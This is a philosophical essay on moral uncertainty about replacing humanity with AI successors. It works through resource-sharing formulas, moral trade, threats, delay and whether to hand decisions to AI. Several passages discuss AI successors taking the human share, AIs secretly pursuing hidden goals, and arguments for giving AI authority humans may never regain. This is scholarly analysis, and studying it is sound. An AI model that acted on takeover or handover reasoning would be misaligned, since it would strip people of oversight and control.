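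Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, examine this kind of arrangement in more detail. They imagine a genie that can do anything physically possible but grants only one wish and can't do our moral reasoning for us. Their candidate wish is to preserve Earth and its surroundings for the life already here, and to remake the rest of the accessible cosmos into whatever has the most moral value. Earth's inhabitants would lose some opportunities for astronomy and space travel, but they have made little use of distant space so far, having launched only five interstellar probes. In *Publications*, Baum calls the version published in the journal *Futures* in 2026 "a rough proposal", and it leaves a lot open, including where the boundary lies and what to aim for on each side of it.

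Baum and Owe find the arguments against favoring one's own species "absolutely compelling", and they don't base the preserve on loyalty to humans. They point out that someone who cared only about other animals could be just as troubled by a plan to replace all life on Earth with something better. They also suggest that the division might be best on a single view that values both preservation and improvement, because Earth is so much richer in life than other known planets that preservation could outweigh improvement only here. Someone certain of that view would choose the same division that Ben reaches by hedging.

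The preserve also offers some insurance against technical failure. If an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the cosmos with smiley faces instead of happy minds, Earth would still contain something of value. But Baum and Owe acknowledge that this works only if the failure doesn't also destroy the preserve's boundary.

They consider letting humans and successors live side by side, perhaps with humans as something like pets, but are skeptical because Earth would then no longer be preserved in any substantial sense. But human-centered views needn't require separation. Someone who values humanity for its own sake might be content with human communities scattered among the successors, as long as those communities lasted.

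### How large the human share should be

These proposals all rely on a difference in how the two kinds of value grow with resources. On the human-centered view, the first resources let humanity survive and flourish, and later ones add less and less. On a species-neutral view that adds up well-being, the last galaxy of happy successors is worth as much as the first. So it makes sense to give humans the resources that matter most to them and leave the rest to successors.

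Shulman and Bostrom note that different ways of handling moral uncertainty might lead us to conclude either that successors should get everything or that humans should keep at least some resources. They find the second conclusion more plausible. A simple model can show when each conclusion follows.

Let s be the share of resources that goes to humans. Suppose that human-centered value, as a fraction of its maximum, is s/(s + k), where k is the share at which humans get half of the maximum. If k is 0.00001, a share of 0.01% secures about 91% of human-centered value, close to the 90 in Ben's table. The species-neutral score falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the human share grows, so it equals 1 − s. With the exchange rate K, the expected choiceworthiness of a division is

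p × s/(s + k) + K(1 − p)(1 − s).

Ben should keep raising the human share as long as the next small amount adds more to the first term than it takes from the second. The first term rises at a rate of pk/(s + k)², and the second falls at a constant rate of K(1 − p). Setting the two rates equal and solving for s gives

s = √(pk / ((1 − p)K)) − k.

If the result is negative, humans should get nothing, and if it is above 1, they should get everything.

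| Credence in the human-centered view (p) | Human share if K = 1 | K = 1,000 | K = 100,000 | Humans get nothing once K reaches |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.10% | 0.002% | 0 | 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.009% | 0 | 100,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.95% | 0.029% | 0.002% | 900,000 |
| 0.99 | 3.1% | 0.098% | 0.009% | 9,900,000 |

Ben gives humans only about 3% of resources even when he is nearly certain of the human-centered view (p at 0.99, with K at 1), because they have so little use for more. The formula takes a square root, so unless the share is already close to zero, an estimate of K that is 100 times too high makes the share only about 10 times too small.

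Sharing is much easier to justify when Ben can adjust the share. When he could only give humans nothing, 0.01%, or everything, sharing was best at p = 0.5 for any K between about 0.1 and 9,000. When he can choose any share, some division is best for any K between about 0.00001 and 100,000. For example, if K is 10,000, 0.01% is too much to give humans, but Ben can cut their share to about 0.002% and still secure 68% of human-centered value.

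Humans still get nothing if K is large enough, because even the first resources they receive raise human-centered value only 100,000 times as fast as they would if that value grew in proportion to resources. At p = 0.5, this happens at any K above 100,000.

The cutoff depends on how much humans need. Suppose k is 0.001, so that humans need a hundred times as much to reach half their maximum. At p = 0.5, their share rises to about 3% if K is 1 but falls to zero if K is 1,000. Greater needs therefore increase humans' share when the stakes are similar, but leave them with nothing when successors have much more at stake.

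A k of 0.00001 is very generous to humans, since it means that they need a hundred million of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's supercluster to achieve half of what the human-centered view values. If one star is enough, k is 10⁻¹³, and at p = 0.5 humans get nothing only if K is at least 10¹³. With that k and a K of one million, which was enough to make Ben defer in the three-futures case, humans should get about 3,000 stars, which would achieve 99.97% of human-centered value. Ben deferred in that case only because he had no share smaller than 0.01% to offer them.

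### If humans keep wanting more

The formula assumes that human-centered value levels off. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, Moorhouse and MacAskill give some reasons to doubt that people's desires level off this way. Someone might want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. People might also compete to have larger works of art than their rivals, and no amount of resources would satisfy them all.

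Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that income. This is weak evidence that people who become vastly richer will want to keep most of what they have.

However, what people want differs from what the human-centered view values. Ben can think humanity is irreplaceable without giving much weight to anyone's desire to own a galaxy. He should worry more if he thinks each additional human life matters, because that part of human-centered value wouldn't level off.

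Suppose that a fraction a of human-centered value grows in proportion to resources and the rest levels off as before. If pa is greater than K(1 − p), giving more to humans is always an improvement, so they should get everything. With p at 0.9 and K at 1, the best share for humans is 0.95% if a is zero and about 2.8% if a is one tenth, but it jumps to 100% once a exceeds one ninth. Ben could therefore be almost sure that humanity needs very little and still be far off about how much to give it.

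### Losses that look small as fractions

Bostrom argues that sparing the Milky Way for humans would achieve a good nearly as great, "in fractional terms", as giving successors everything, and that someone could spare it and still place great weight on morality. Häggström objects that the choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in the other galaxies is irrelevant. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings when the same galaxy could have held 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He compares pointing to the other galaxies to excusing a murder because more than seven billion other people are still alive.

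Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve over hedonium everywhere, but he doesn't know what he would do if the choice were his. He objects to describing the preserve as a minor departure from morality if morality really requires maximizing pleasure.

We can use the share formula to identify what this disagreement is about. Suppose astronomers discover that the accessible universe is twice as large as they thought. The amount that humans need stays the same, so k is halved. If Ben assigns a fixed value to each successor's life, K doubles because there could be twice as many successors. Humans should then get half their previous share of twice the resources, which is the same amount as before. Häggström would expect this result, since having more galaxies elsewhere doesn't reduce what successors lose when this one is set aside.

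If Ben instead fixes K by giving the two views equal ranges, K doesn't change when the universe turns out to be larger. The amount of resources humans should get then grows by about 40%, unless K is close to the cutoff. The other galaxies make the loss of the Milky Way seem less important only because each successor's life now counts for half as much.

Someone who is certain that only pleasure matters doesn't seem to have a good answer to Häggström. Ben can answer that he isn't certain, but his answer is weaker if he assigns a fixed value to each life. Bostrom estimates that a single star could support 10¹⁰ humans or 10²⁵ simulated minds. At p = 0.5, and ignoring any difference in happiness, Ben should reserve a star for humans only if each human life matters at least 10¹⁵ times as much on the human-centered view as each successor life does on the species-neutral one. Human lives might matter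 that much on the last star with humans on it, if humanity's survival depends on that star, but this is much harder to believe about a second star.

### Objections that distance doesn't answer

Separate regions work well for people who care mainly about what happens near them, but many moral views apply everywhere. A person who thinks factory farming is a terrible wrong will still object to it even if everyone in another galaxy is vegan. Someone who wants to protect ecosystems and someone who wants to end the suffering of the wild animals in them will disagree about every planet that has wild animals.

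Bentham's Bulldog accepts that common-sense morality would object to some uses of distant space, such as giant torture chambers. The "repugnant conclusion" is the claim that an enormous population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. If careful reasoning led the AIs to create that enormous population, most people might also be horrified, no matter how far away it was.

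Baum and Owe discuss people who think we should leave the whole cosmos roughly as it is, because the natural processes that shape planets and stars have value even where nothing lives. These people could accept a preserve around Earth but not the remaking of everything else. Baum and Owe reply that hardly anyone would think it good to turn Earth into another dead planet, and infer that turning dead planets into something like Earth would be an improvement. This inference seems right for a planet with forests and animals, but less convincing for hedonium, which someone who loves wild places might like even less than bare rock.

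The same problem arises inside the human region. Adelstein suggests giving humans "unfettered control" there and concedes that they might commit serious moral errors, but considers that risk worth accepting for good values in the rest of the universe. The harm could be much greater than the size of the region suggests. If resources used to produce suffering did 10,000 times as much harm as the same resources could do good, humans could cancel out everything good in the universe with 0.01% of its resources, which is their share in the three-futures case.

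Few people in a region reserved for humans would want to mistreat digital minds, but somebody might do so for entertainment or out of indifference. Shulman and Bostrom think that a compromise should include measures against very efficient ways of producing suffering, even if humans lose something as a result. Humans would then have their own region, but with limits on what they could do there.

### Trade between groups with different values

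Ben divides resources because he is unsure what is right, but people who have no doubts can arrive at the same division through moral trade. A moral trade is an exchange that people make because it improves the world by their own standards. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie wants people to recycle more and Bob hates litter, so he starts to recycle and in exchange she stops littering.

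Suppose two groups each own half of every galaxy. One cares mostly about human life in the Milky Way, and the other wants as many happy successors as possible and doesn't mind where they live. If the first group trades its half of every other galaxy for the second group's half of the Milky Way, it gets the whole Milky Way, and the second group gives up half a galaxy and gains about fifty billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar arrangement, and think each group could get nearly everything it wants even if one is much smaller than the other.

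Groups can also trade because they differ over timing or risk. One may want resources soon, for people alive now, while another is willing to wait. Some groups may be able to pursue their goals with the same resources. If one values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise, which might satisfy each group almost as well as having all the resources to itself.

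Two groups have less to gain from trade if each would get twice as much value from twice the resources. Groups that want to fill the universe with the best possible minds, but disagree about which minds those are, might gain almost nothing by trading. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to people who agree on the importance of worship but worship different gods. Supporters of successors might therefore find it easier to trade with people who want to preserve humanity than with one another.

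The timing of these deals matters too. People who aren't yet rich may settle for the things they need most. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that once people have those, their remaining wants may grow in proportion to resources and be harder to satisfy. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. Two groups that each have an even chance of ending up in control might both prefer a guaranteed division to the gamble, but once one group had won, it would have much less reason to offer a division.

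Unlike hedging, trade gives people influence according to what they own, not how plausible their views are. If only a few people hold power, many views may have no one to trade on their behalf. Majority voting could also block a deal. A human majority might ban digital minds everywhere, including in galaxies that no human cares about, and the minority who valued those minds would have no way to buy an exception.

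### Threats

Groups that can bargain can also make threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat, and if he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. Either way, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice, which he wouldn't think if she had offered him a trade.

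If resources were divided between humans and successors, each side could threaten the other. Successors could threaten to destroy the human region, which holds nearly everything of value on the human-centered view. Humans could threaten to create digital minds that suffer. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out that threat could cancel the value of the rest of the universe using very few resources, for the same reason that a badly run human region could.

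Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if threats use up a small but meaningful fraction of the future's resources, trade is likely to produce a future close to the best possible one only under fairly narrow conditions: value must have an upper limit, goods must be able to make up for bads in a single total, and bads must not be weighted very heavily. If nobody could carry out threats, they would be more optimistic about every kind of view they consider except those on which value grows in proportion to resources.

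Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that we should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires large sacrifices. Advanced AI might help groups make unbreakable contracts, but the same ability may let a group bind itself to carry out a threat. They are not sure that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that the system would last. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats than others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

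### Whether successors would keep the agreement

A human region would need only a small share of resources, which is a good reason for Ben to favor one, but successors won't necessarily give up that share. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) responds to people who expect AIs far more capable than humans to leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it.

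This is a good argument about AIs that don't care about humans. Ben hopes for successors with moral views of their own, but such successors could be dangerous too. A successor certain of the species-neutral view would have a p of 0, so the share formula would give humans nothing. Shulman and Bostrom observe that once such successors exist, under simple utilitarianism we should transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful.

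Ben should therefore compare sharing with never creating successors at all. Suppose there is some chance that successors will eventually take the human share, leaving nothing of value on the human-centered view. Since a small share otherwise secures nearly all of human-centered value, sharing is better than keeping everything for humans only if that chance is below about

K(1 − p) / p.

If K is 1, Ben can accept almost any risk at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9 the risk must be below about 11%, and at p = 0.99 below about 1%. So the people who most want to protect humanity can accept sharing only if they have strong evidence that the agreement will last.

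Shulman and Bostrom suggest making most digital minds happy and motivated to uphold the arrangement, including when they design later generations. Humans wouldn't have to remain powerful enough to defend themselves, because most successors would defend them. But we might object to designing minds so that they consent. Many people would be uneasy about editing children's genes to make them respect their parents' property, although they happily teach children to respect it.

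Shulman and Bostrom see two relevant differences between shaping a child's preferences and shaping a digital mind's. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. A child with engineered loyalties might also have deeper desires that conflict with them and grow up guilty or frustrated, while designers might be able to give a digital mind the same loyalties without inner conflict.

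These differences support the claim that the designers wouldn't be harming the minds they create. They do little to make the minds' agreement meaningful, since minds built to accept 99.99% of resources could as easily have been built to accept 1%. Ben can't learn whether the division is fair to successors by asking successors designed to approve of it. He could instead ask whether he would accept the reverse arrangement, in which successors designed humans to be content with almost nothing.

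### Equal treatment

Protecting the human share might also require laws that treat digital minds as less than equal. Shulman and Bostrom use the example of a universal basic income. In their energy example, the resources that keep one human alive for a month would support 120 months of digital life. If digital minds multiplied until an equal monthly payment was just enough to support one of them, it would keep a human alive for about six hours. Paying according to need would also give most of the money to digital minds, because it would do more good there.

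Equal voting rights would give digital minds control over taxes and property once they formed a large majority. Adelstein welcomes this and thinks granting them political rights is one of the more promising ways to hand decisions over to them. But humans would then keep the solar system only as long as the majority let them.

Shulman and Bostrom test such arrangements against two principles. Two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of, or if they differ only in how they came into existence. Under these principles, Ben can't defend a human privilege merely by pointing out that humans are biological or were born.

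The principles allow laws that respond to differences in what beings can do. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably limit the practice or require parents to show that they could support their children. If people could copy themselves before an election, they might have to share one vote with their copies. Similar rules for digital minds wouldn't be discriminatory, and would prevent successors from taking over a shared budget or parliament just by multiplying.

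But limits on copying don't explain why humans should have so much to begin with. If ten billion humans received 0.01% of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster, every ten humans would share one star, while each of the successors' stars could hold 10²⁵ minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare humans to other minorities that people protect at considerable expense, including the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family. The comparison supports giving humans what they need to live well, but not giving each human a trillion trillion times as much space as each successor.

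One of Ben's reasons for favoring humans could also disappear. He may give some credence to the view that existing people take priority. This view favors humans only until successors exist, because successors would then be existing people too. Suppose Ben's p is 0.6, including 0.15 for this view. Once successors exist, only the other 0.45 favors humans, and with K at 1 the best share for humans falls from about 0.39% to 0.29%. Ben would then have to decide whether his promise entitles humans to keep the larger share he had set aside, even though he would no longer give them as much.

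Successors may eventually face the same choice. Baum and Owe imagine that, as successors spread outward, they discover how to create minds even better than their own. They could then replace themselves, or keep the region they already occupy and leave the space beyond it to the newer minds. Successors who hope that later minds will spare them have some reason to set a precedent by sparing humans, unless they are sure that nothing better than themselves will ever exist.

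## Waiting, moral learning and irreversible choices

If Ben doesn't trust successors to leave humans their share, he can put off creating them. Waiting appeals to someone who is morally uncertain because replacing humanity can't be undone if it turns out to be a mistake. Successors might rebuild the species from stored DNA, but only if they wanted to, and the people and cultures that had died out wouldn't come back. While he waits, Ben may learn something about which view is true, and he can still create successors if he decides he should have done so sooner.

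### What moral learning is worth

Suppose that sharing is impossible, p is 0.5 and K is 1. If Ben chooses now, either extreme has an expected score of 50. If he waits, there is a probability q that he will learn which view is true, choose the future it ranks first and get 100. Otherwise he is no wiser and gets an expected 50. Delay also destroys a fraction c of the value of whatever he chooses. Waiting is then worth

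(1 − c)(100q + 50(1 − q)) = (1 − c)(50 + 50q),

which is more than 50 if

c < q / (1 + q).

A 20% chance of learning the truth therefore justifies losing up to about 17% of the future's value.

The more confident Ben is, the less he should give up to learn more. He should wait only if c is below q(1 − m) / (m + q(1 − m)), where m is his credence in the view he finds more likely.

| Credence in the likelier view (m) | Loss worth accepting for a 5% chance of learning the truth | For a 20% chance | For a 50% chance |
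|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.7 | 2.1% | 7.9% | 17.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

These figures are the same whichever view is more likely. Someone who is 70% confident in species neutrality should still keep humanity going for now if she has a 20% chance of learning the truth and delay reduces the value achieved by less than about 8%.

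Moral arguments rarely prove a view true, but weaker evidence can be as valuable as a chance of proof. Suppose Ben is sure to hear an argument that will raise his credence in one of the views from 0.5 to 0.6, as in Gustafsson's objection to My Favorite Theory. Acting on the view it favors gives him an expected score of 60, the same as a 20% chance of learning the truth for certain. But he shouldn't give up anything to hear an argument that can't change his choice. If p is 0.7 and the argument will move it to either 0.6 or 0.8, he will choose the humans-only future either way.

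Waiting is also worth much less if Ben can share, because sharing and waiting protect him against the same mistake, and either one leaves him little need for the other. At p = 0.5, sharing averages about 95, so learning the truth would gain him only about 5 points, and a 20% chance of learning it justifies losing only about 1% by waiting.

The size of q is hard to estimate. Science can't answer Ben's question, and philosophers have argued about impartiality for centuries without settling it. People can also change their minds without learning anything. If only humans decide what happens after the wait, self-interest may convince them that humanity is irreplaceable whether or not it is. They would then always choose the humans-only future, which still scores 50 at p = 0.5, so the delay would gain nothing.

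### What delay costs

In 2003, Bostrom gave a reason to think that c is tiny. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades in settling space wastes a very small fraction of the lives they could support. A one-percentage-point cut in the risk of never settling space would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritize reducing that risk over settling space sooner.

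If 1% of the future is worth 10 million years of delay, then 17% is worth about 170 million years, far longer than Ben could need. At p = 0.5 and any K of at least 1, he should wait if c is below q/(K + q). If K were one million and he had a 20% chance of learning the truth, he could lose only a five-millionth of the future's value, but this is still about 200 years of delay.

The greater danger is that something will destroy both futures while he waits. If each year brings a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone and prevents any successors, the total risk reaches 17% after about 180 years, or after about 18 years if the annual chance is 1%.

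Many people apply Bostrom's argument to AI. They say that advanced AI might destroy humanity, that delay gives researchers time to make it safer, and that the benefit of a safer future far outweighs the harm of waiting. But Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat to "Earth-originating intelligent life" or its potential. An asteroid that killed everyone would clearly fit that definition, but AIs that killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilization might not. Some critics therefore think that the usual case for delaying AI depends on favoring the human species. They say that utilitarians who want a delay need to show that an AI civilization would contain less well-being than a human one, perhaps because the AIs would feel nothing or would suffer, and that people who call for delay rarely try to do so. The critics accept that a violent takeover would be terrible for the people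 alive at the time.

This is a good objection to treating AI like an asteroid, but someone can favor delay without favoring humans. Suppose that, on the species-neutral view, a human civilization is worth 100 and an AI civilization is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing. Choosing either now has an expected value of 100. If we could first find out what the AI civilization would be worth, we would choose it when it was worth 200 and the human one otherwise, for an average of 150. Finding out would be worth losing up to a third of the future's value. So even if we have no idea which civilization would be better, we have a strong impartial reason to investigate before we make either one impossible.

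Delay looks more expensive to someone who gives priority to existing people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only their interests and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The simplest model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. Superintelligence might keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy if the chance that it killed everyone was below

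1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

If people would live only 20 years longer, the chance would have to be below 33%.

A further model allows for safety work that reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but in the model about one person in 40 dies each year who might otherwise have lived for centuries. Bostrom's formula gives these delays as the best for life expectancy:

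| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | If it starts at 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting isn't worthwhile if progress is only 1% a year, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is 90% a year. Even after the longest delay considered here, the launch has a 19% chance of killing everyone.

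Bostrom also considers models in which safety work goes fastest once researchers have a finished system to test. In these models, the best policy is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't think the models are enough to settle what governments should do.

None of this supports replacing humanity, because existing people gain only if they survive. The paper also sets aside future generations and the moral status of digital minds. But it shows that human-centered views can have different implications for delay. Someone who cares only about humanity's final value loses little by waiting as long as humanity lasts, whereas someone who gives priority to existing people has to count the 170,000 who die every day. Ben can partly satisfy both views, because people could use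 advanced AI to cure diseases while putting off the question of who should inherit the universe. Most of the loss that Bostrom calculates comes from delaying the technology, and Ben can postpone replacing anyone without delaying it.

### When waiting doesn't end

Bostrom lists many ways a pause in AI development could go wrong, including a short moratorium becoming a permanent ban. People might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who dreads the cold water and keeps deciding to get in a minute later. Or the people in charge might always be neither very old nor very ill, so they could expect to live through a delay of a few decades. By then, others like them would have taken their place. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about cases where a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

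If Ben is evenly divided between the views, the danger of getting stuck only makes waiting less useful. With a 50% chance that the wait never ends, a 20% chance of learning the truth is worth no more than a 10% chance would otherwise be. Waiting then justifies losing about 9% of the future's value instead of 17%.

The danger is more serious for someone who favors successors, because getting stuck would leave her with the future she thinks is probably worse. Suppose her p is 0.3 and she has a 50% chance of learning the truth if the wait ends. Choosing successors now scores 70. Waiting scores 85 if it ends and 30 if it doesn't. Even if delay itself loses no value, she should wait only if the chance of getting stuck is below about 27%.

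People could also get stuck without banning anything, by using advanced AI to fix present human values permanently in laws, institutions or the AIs' own goals. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to the ancient Egyptians forcing every later society to share their values. Nearly every past society made terrible moral mistakes, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first that didn't. Locking in our values could be as irreversible as replacing humanity. Ben's argument for caution counts against both, so he can't use it to defend a humans-only future that nobody is ever allowed to reconsider.

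But values don't necessarily improve when people leave them open. Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, expects that without a deliberate effort to reflect, the values that last will be those best at spreading, which may be neither true nor anything like ours. If that is right, a long wait could make Ben's decision worse unless he also acts to protect moral inquiry.

### Handing the decision to AI

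Adelstein would protect it by handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values as they learn. These AIs could be more virtuous than people because their designers can aim for virtue, whereas humans evolved without that aim. They could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

The case depends heavily on how much better their decisions would be. Adelstein guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by the right view. Without a handover, Adelstein expects an unguided future, with less than 10% of the value of the compromise. Together, these guesses make the best future worth more than 100 times as much as the unguided one, so a handover with more than a 1% chance of producing the best future would be worthwhile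 even if it otherwise produced nothing of value. This reasoning is much like deferring to the view with more at stake, and it is only as convincing as the guesses about value.

Handing over decisions is different from replacing humanity, since people could live good lives without making the most important choices. Ben could treat the AIs as a way of learning which view is true. Suppose they would pick one of the two extremes and be right 90% of the time. Handing over the decision would then score 90 at K = 1, compared with 50 for guessing. But if Ben could share the future himself, he would score about 95, so he should hand over the decision only if the AIs were right more than 95% of the time or might choose to share too.

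Adelstein sets six conditions for handing most critical decisions to AIs. People should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't secretly pursuing other goals. The AIs should be good at philosophy and interested in moral truth, which means they will sometimes hold views that no human holds. They should be unwilling to lock in their current values and should change their preferences only for good reasons. They should be far more intelligent than humans. They should have made good decisions where less was at stake, such as in running a company. Finally, people should spend a period making the important decisions in consultation with them.

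One alternative is to keep humans in charge permanently and let AIs advise them. Adelstein replies that an amateur with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. People might also ignore good advice, just as they often keep eating meat or don't give away more money even after becoming convinced that they should. The chess comparison assumes that we can recognize the better player. Carlsen shows his skill by winning games under rules that everyone accepts, but we would have no similar test of whether an AI was right that humanity should give way to successors.

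Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs reason better than the best humans, and requiring AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone acts on it. Agreement would make it harder for one company to impose its values, but it would be weaker evidence of truth if the companies had trained their AIs on the same books and rewarded the same kinds of answers. In a Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse doubts that AIs can improve their philosophy enough by repeatedly evaluating their own work. The podcast also covers the danger that trainers will reject any moral conclusion that strikes humans as weird, and so lock in something mediocre. This would be a serious problem for Ben, because trainers might reject the claim that humanity should end without considering the argument.

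Others object that a handover would deprive humans of political power. Adelstein points out that voters already give power to representatives, and that excluding digital minds from power might disenfranchise far more beings than including them would. However, voters can remove their representatives, and it isn't clear that people could remove AIs much more capable than themselves.

Adelstein hopes to make an early handover reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, and sees no obvious reason why leaving power with humans, who might later pass it to AIs, is safer than giving it to AIs, who might later pass it back. But Adelstein also thinks competition will push people toward giving AIs more control, and that humans are unlikely to still be making the important decisions in the distant future. If so, humans can probably hand over power later but may never get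 it back once they do, which is a reason to keep it in human hands until the AIs have met the conditions.

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should hand authority to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken against this without naming Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug, and that Axios stood by its report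 on the employees' views.

### Uncertainty about how to treat risk

Ben may also be unsure how cautious he should be. Maximizing expected value treats an even chance of 100 or nothing as worth 50. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a theory that lets people give bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would justify. On this theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse one plus r(x) times the difference between them, where x is the probability of the better outcome. If r(x) = x², an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25.

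Buchak also argues that we should be very risk-avoidant when we choose for future people, because we don't know what risks they would accept. Mogensen doubts this argument but thinks it could still affect the choices of someone who gives its conclusion some credence. Suppose someone is 80% confident in maximizing expected value and 20% confident that the squared rule is required. Averaging the two values, weighted by confidence, makes the gamble worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 25 = 45, so this person acts as if they were slightly risk-avoidant. Mogensen knows of nobody who seriously thinks we should seek out risks on behalf of future people, so no opposite view cancels this effect.

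The effect disappears if avoiding risk is permitted but not required. A view that lets people choose their own attitude to risk also lets them maximize expected value. Someone unsure between this view and one that requires maximizing expected value should therefore maximize it, since both views allow that and only the first allows avoiding risk. Mogensen notes that this doesn't hold if the permissive view requires people to act on the attitude to risk they already have, because a cautious person would then violate it by maximizing expected value.

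If Ben applied the squared rule to his moral uncertainty, he would have more reason to share and often more reason to wait. With p at 0.5 and K at 1, either extreme is worth 25 and sharing is worth about 92.5. If sharing is impossible, a 20% chance of learning the truth raises his chance of choosing correctly from 50% to 60%, which makes waiting worth 36. He should accept a guaranteed loss of up to about 31% of the future's value in order to wait, compared with 17% before. But if delay instead risks losing everything, the limit stays at 17%, because waiting adds to the risk he wants to avoid.

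Richard Pettigrew argues in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that avoiding risk may favor human extinction, because a long human future could contain unfathomable suffering as well as vast happiness. Mogensen describes a model in which, if we survive, a long and happy future has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an equally long and miserable one has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Expected value favors survival because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. The squared rule reduces the weight of the happy future to 1 in 10 billion and roughly doubles the weight of the miserable one. The misery then outweighs everything else, so the rule favors extinction.

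The same reasoning counts against successors, since a supercluster full of digital minds could go far better or far worse than a small human civilization. A risk-avoidant person might therefore prefer the human civilization, but she might also prefer an empty universe to both.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that we shouldn't hasten extinction even if considerable risk aversion is justified. They also doubt that we have to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen argues that respecting those attitudes doesn't require us to avoid risk on behalf of future generations. One difficulty is that some future people may never exist, depending on what we choose. A gamble has no definite value for someone who doesn't exist in some of its outcomes, so we can't work out what each person would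 want and add up the results.

Mogensen also denies that extinction is the safe option. Animals would survive many of the disasters that could kill us, and their lives might go well or badly. If AI caused our extinction, it might then control our part of the universe with values we can't predict. We also don't know how much happiness or suffering exists elsewhere, so every option is already a gamble on how good the universe is. This makes a risk-avoidant person behave more like someone who maximizes expected value. Mogensen adds to the model a 20% chance that the rest of the universe contains a million times as much misery as the worst human future, and a 20% chance that it contains a million times as much happiness as the best. Survival then ranks above extinction under the squared rule, and it still does if r raises probabilities to the 21st power.
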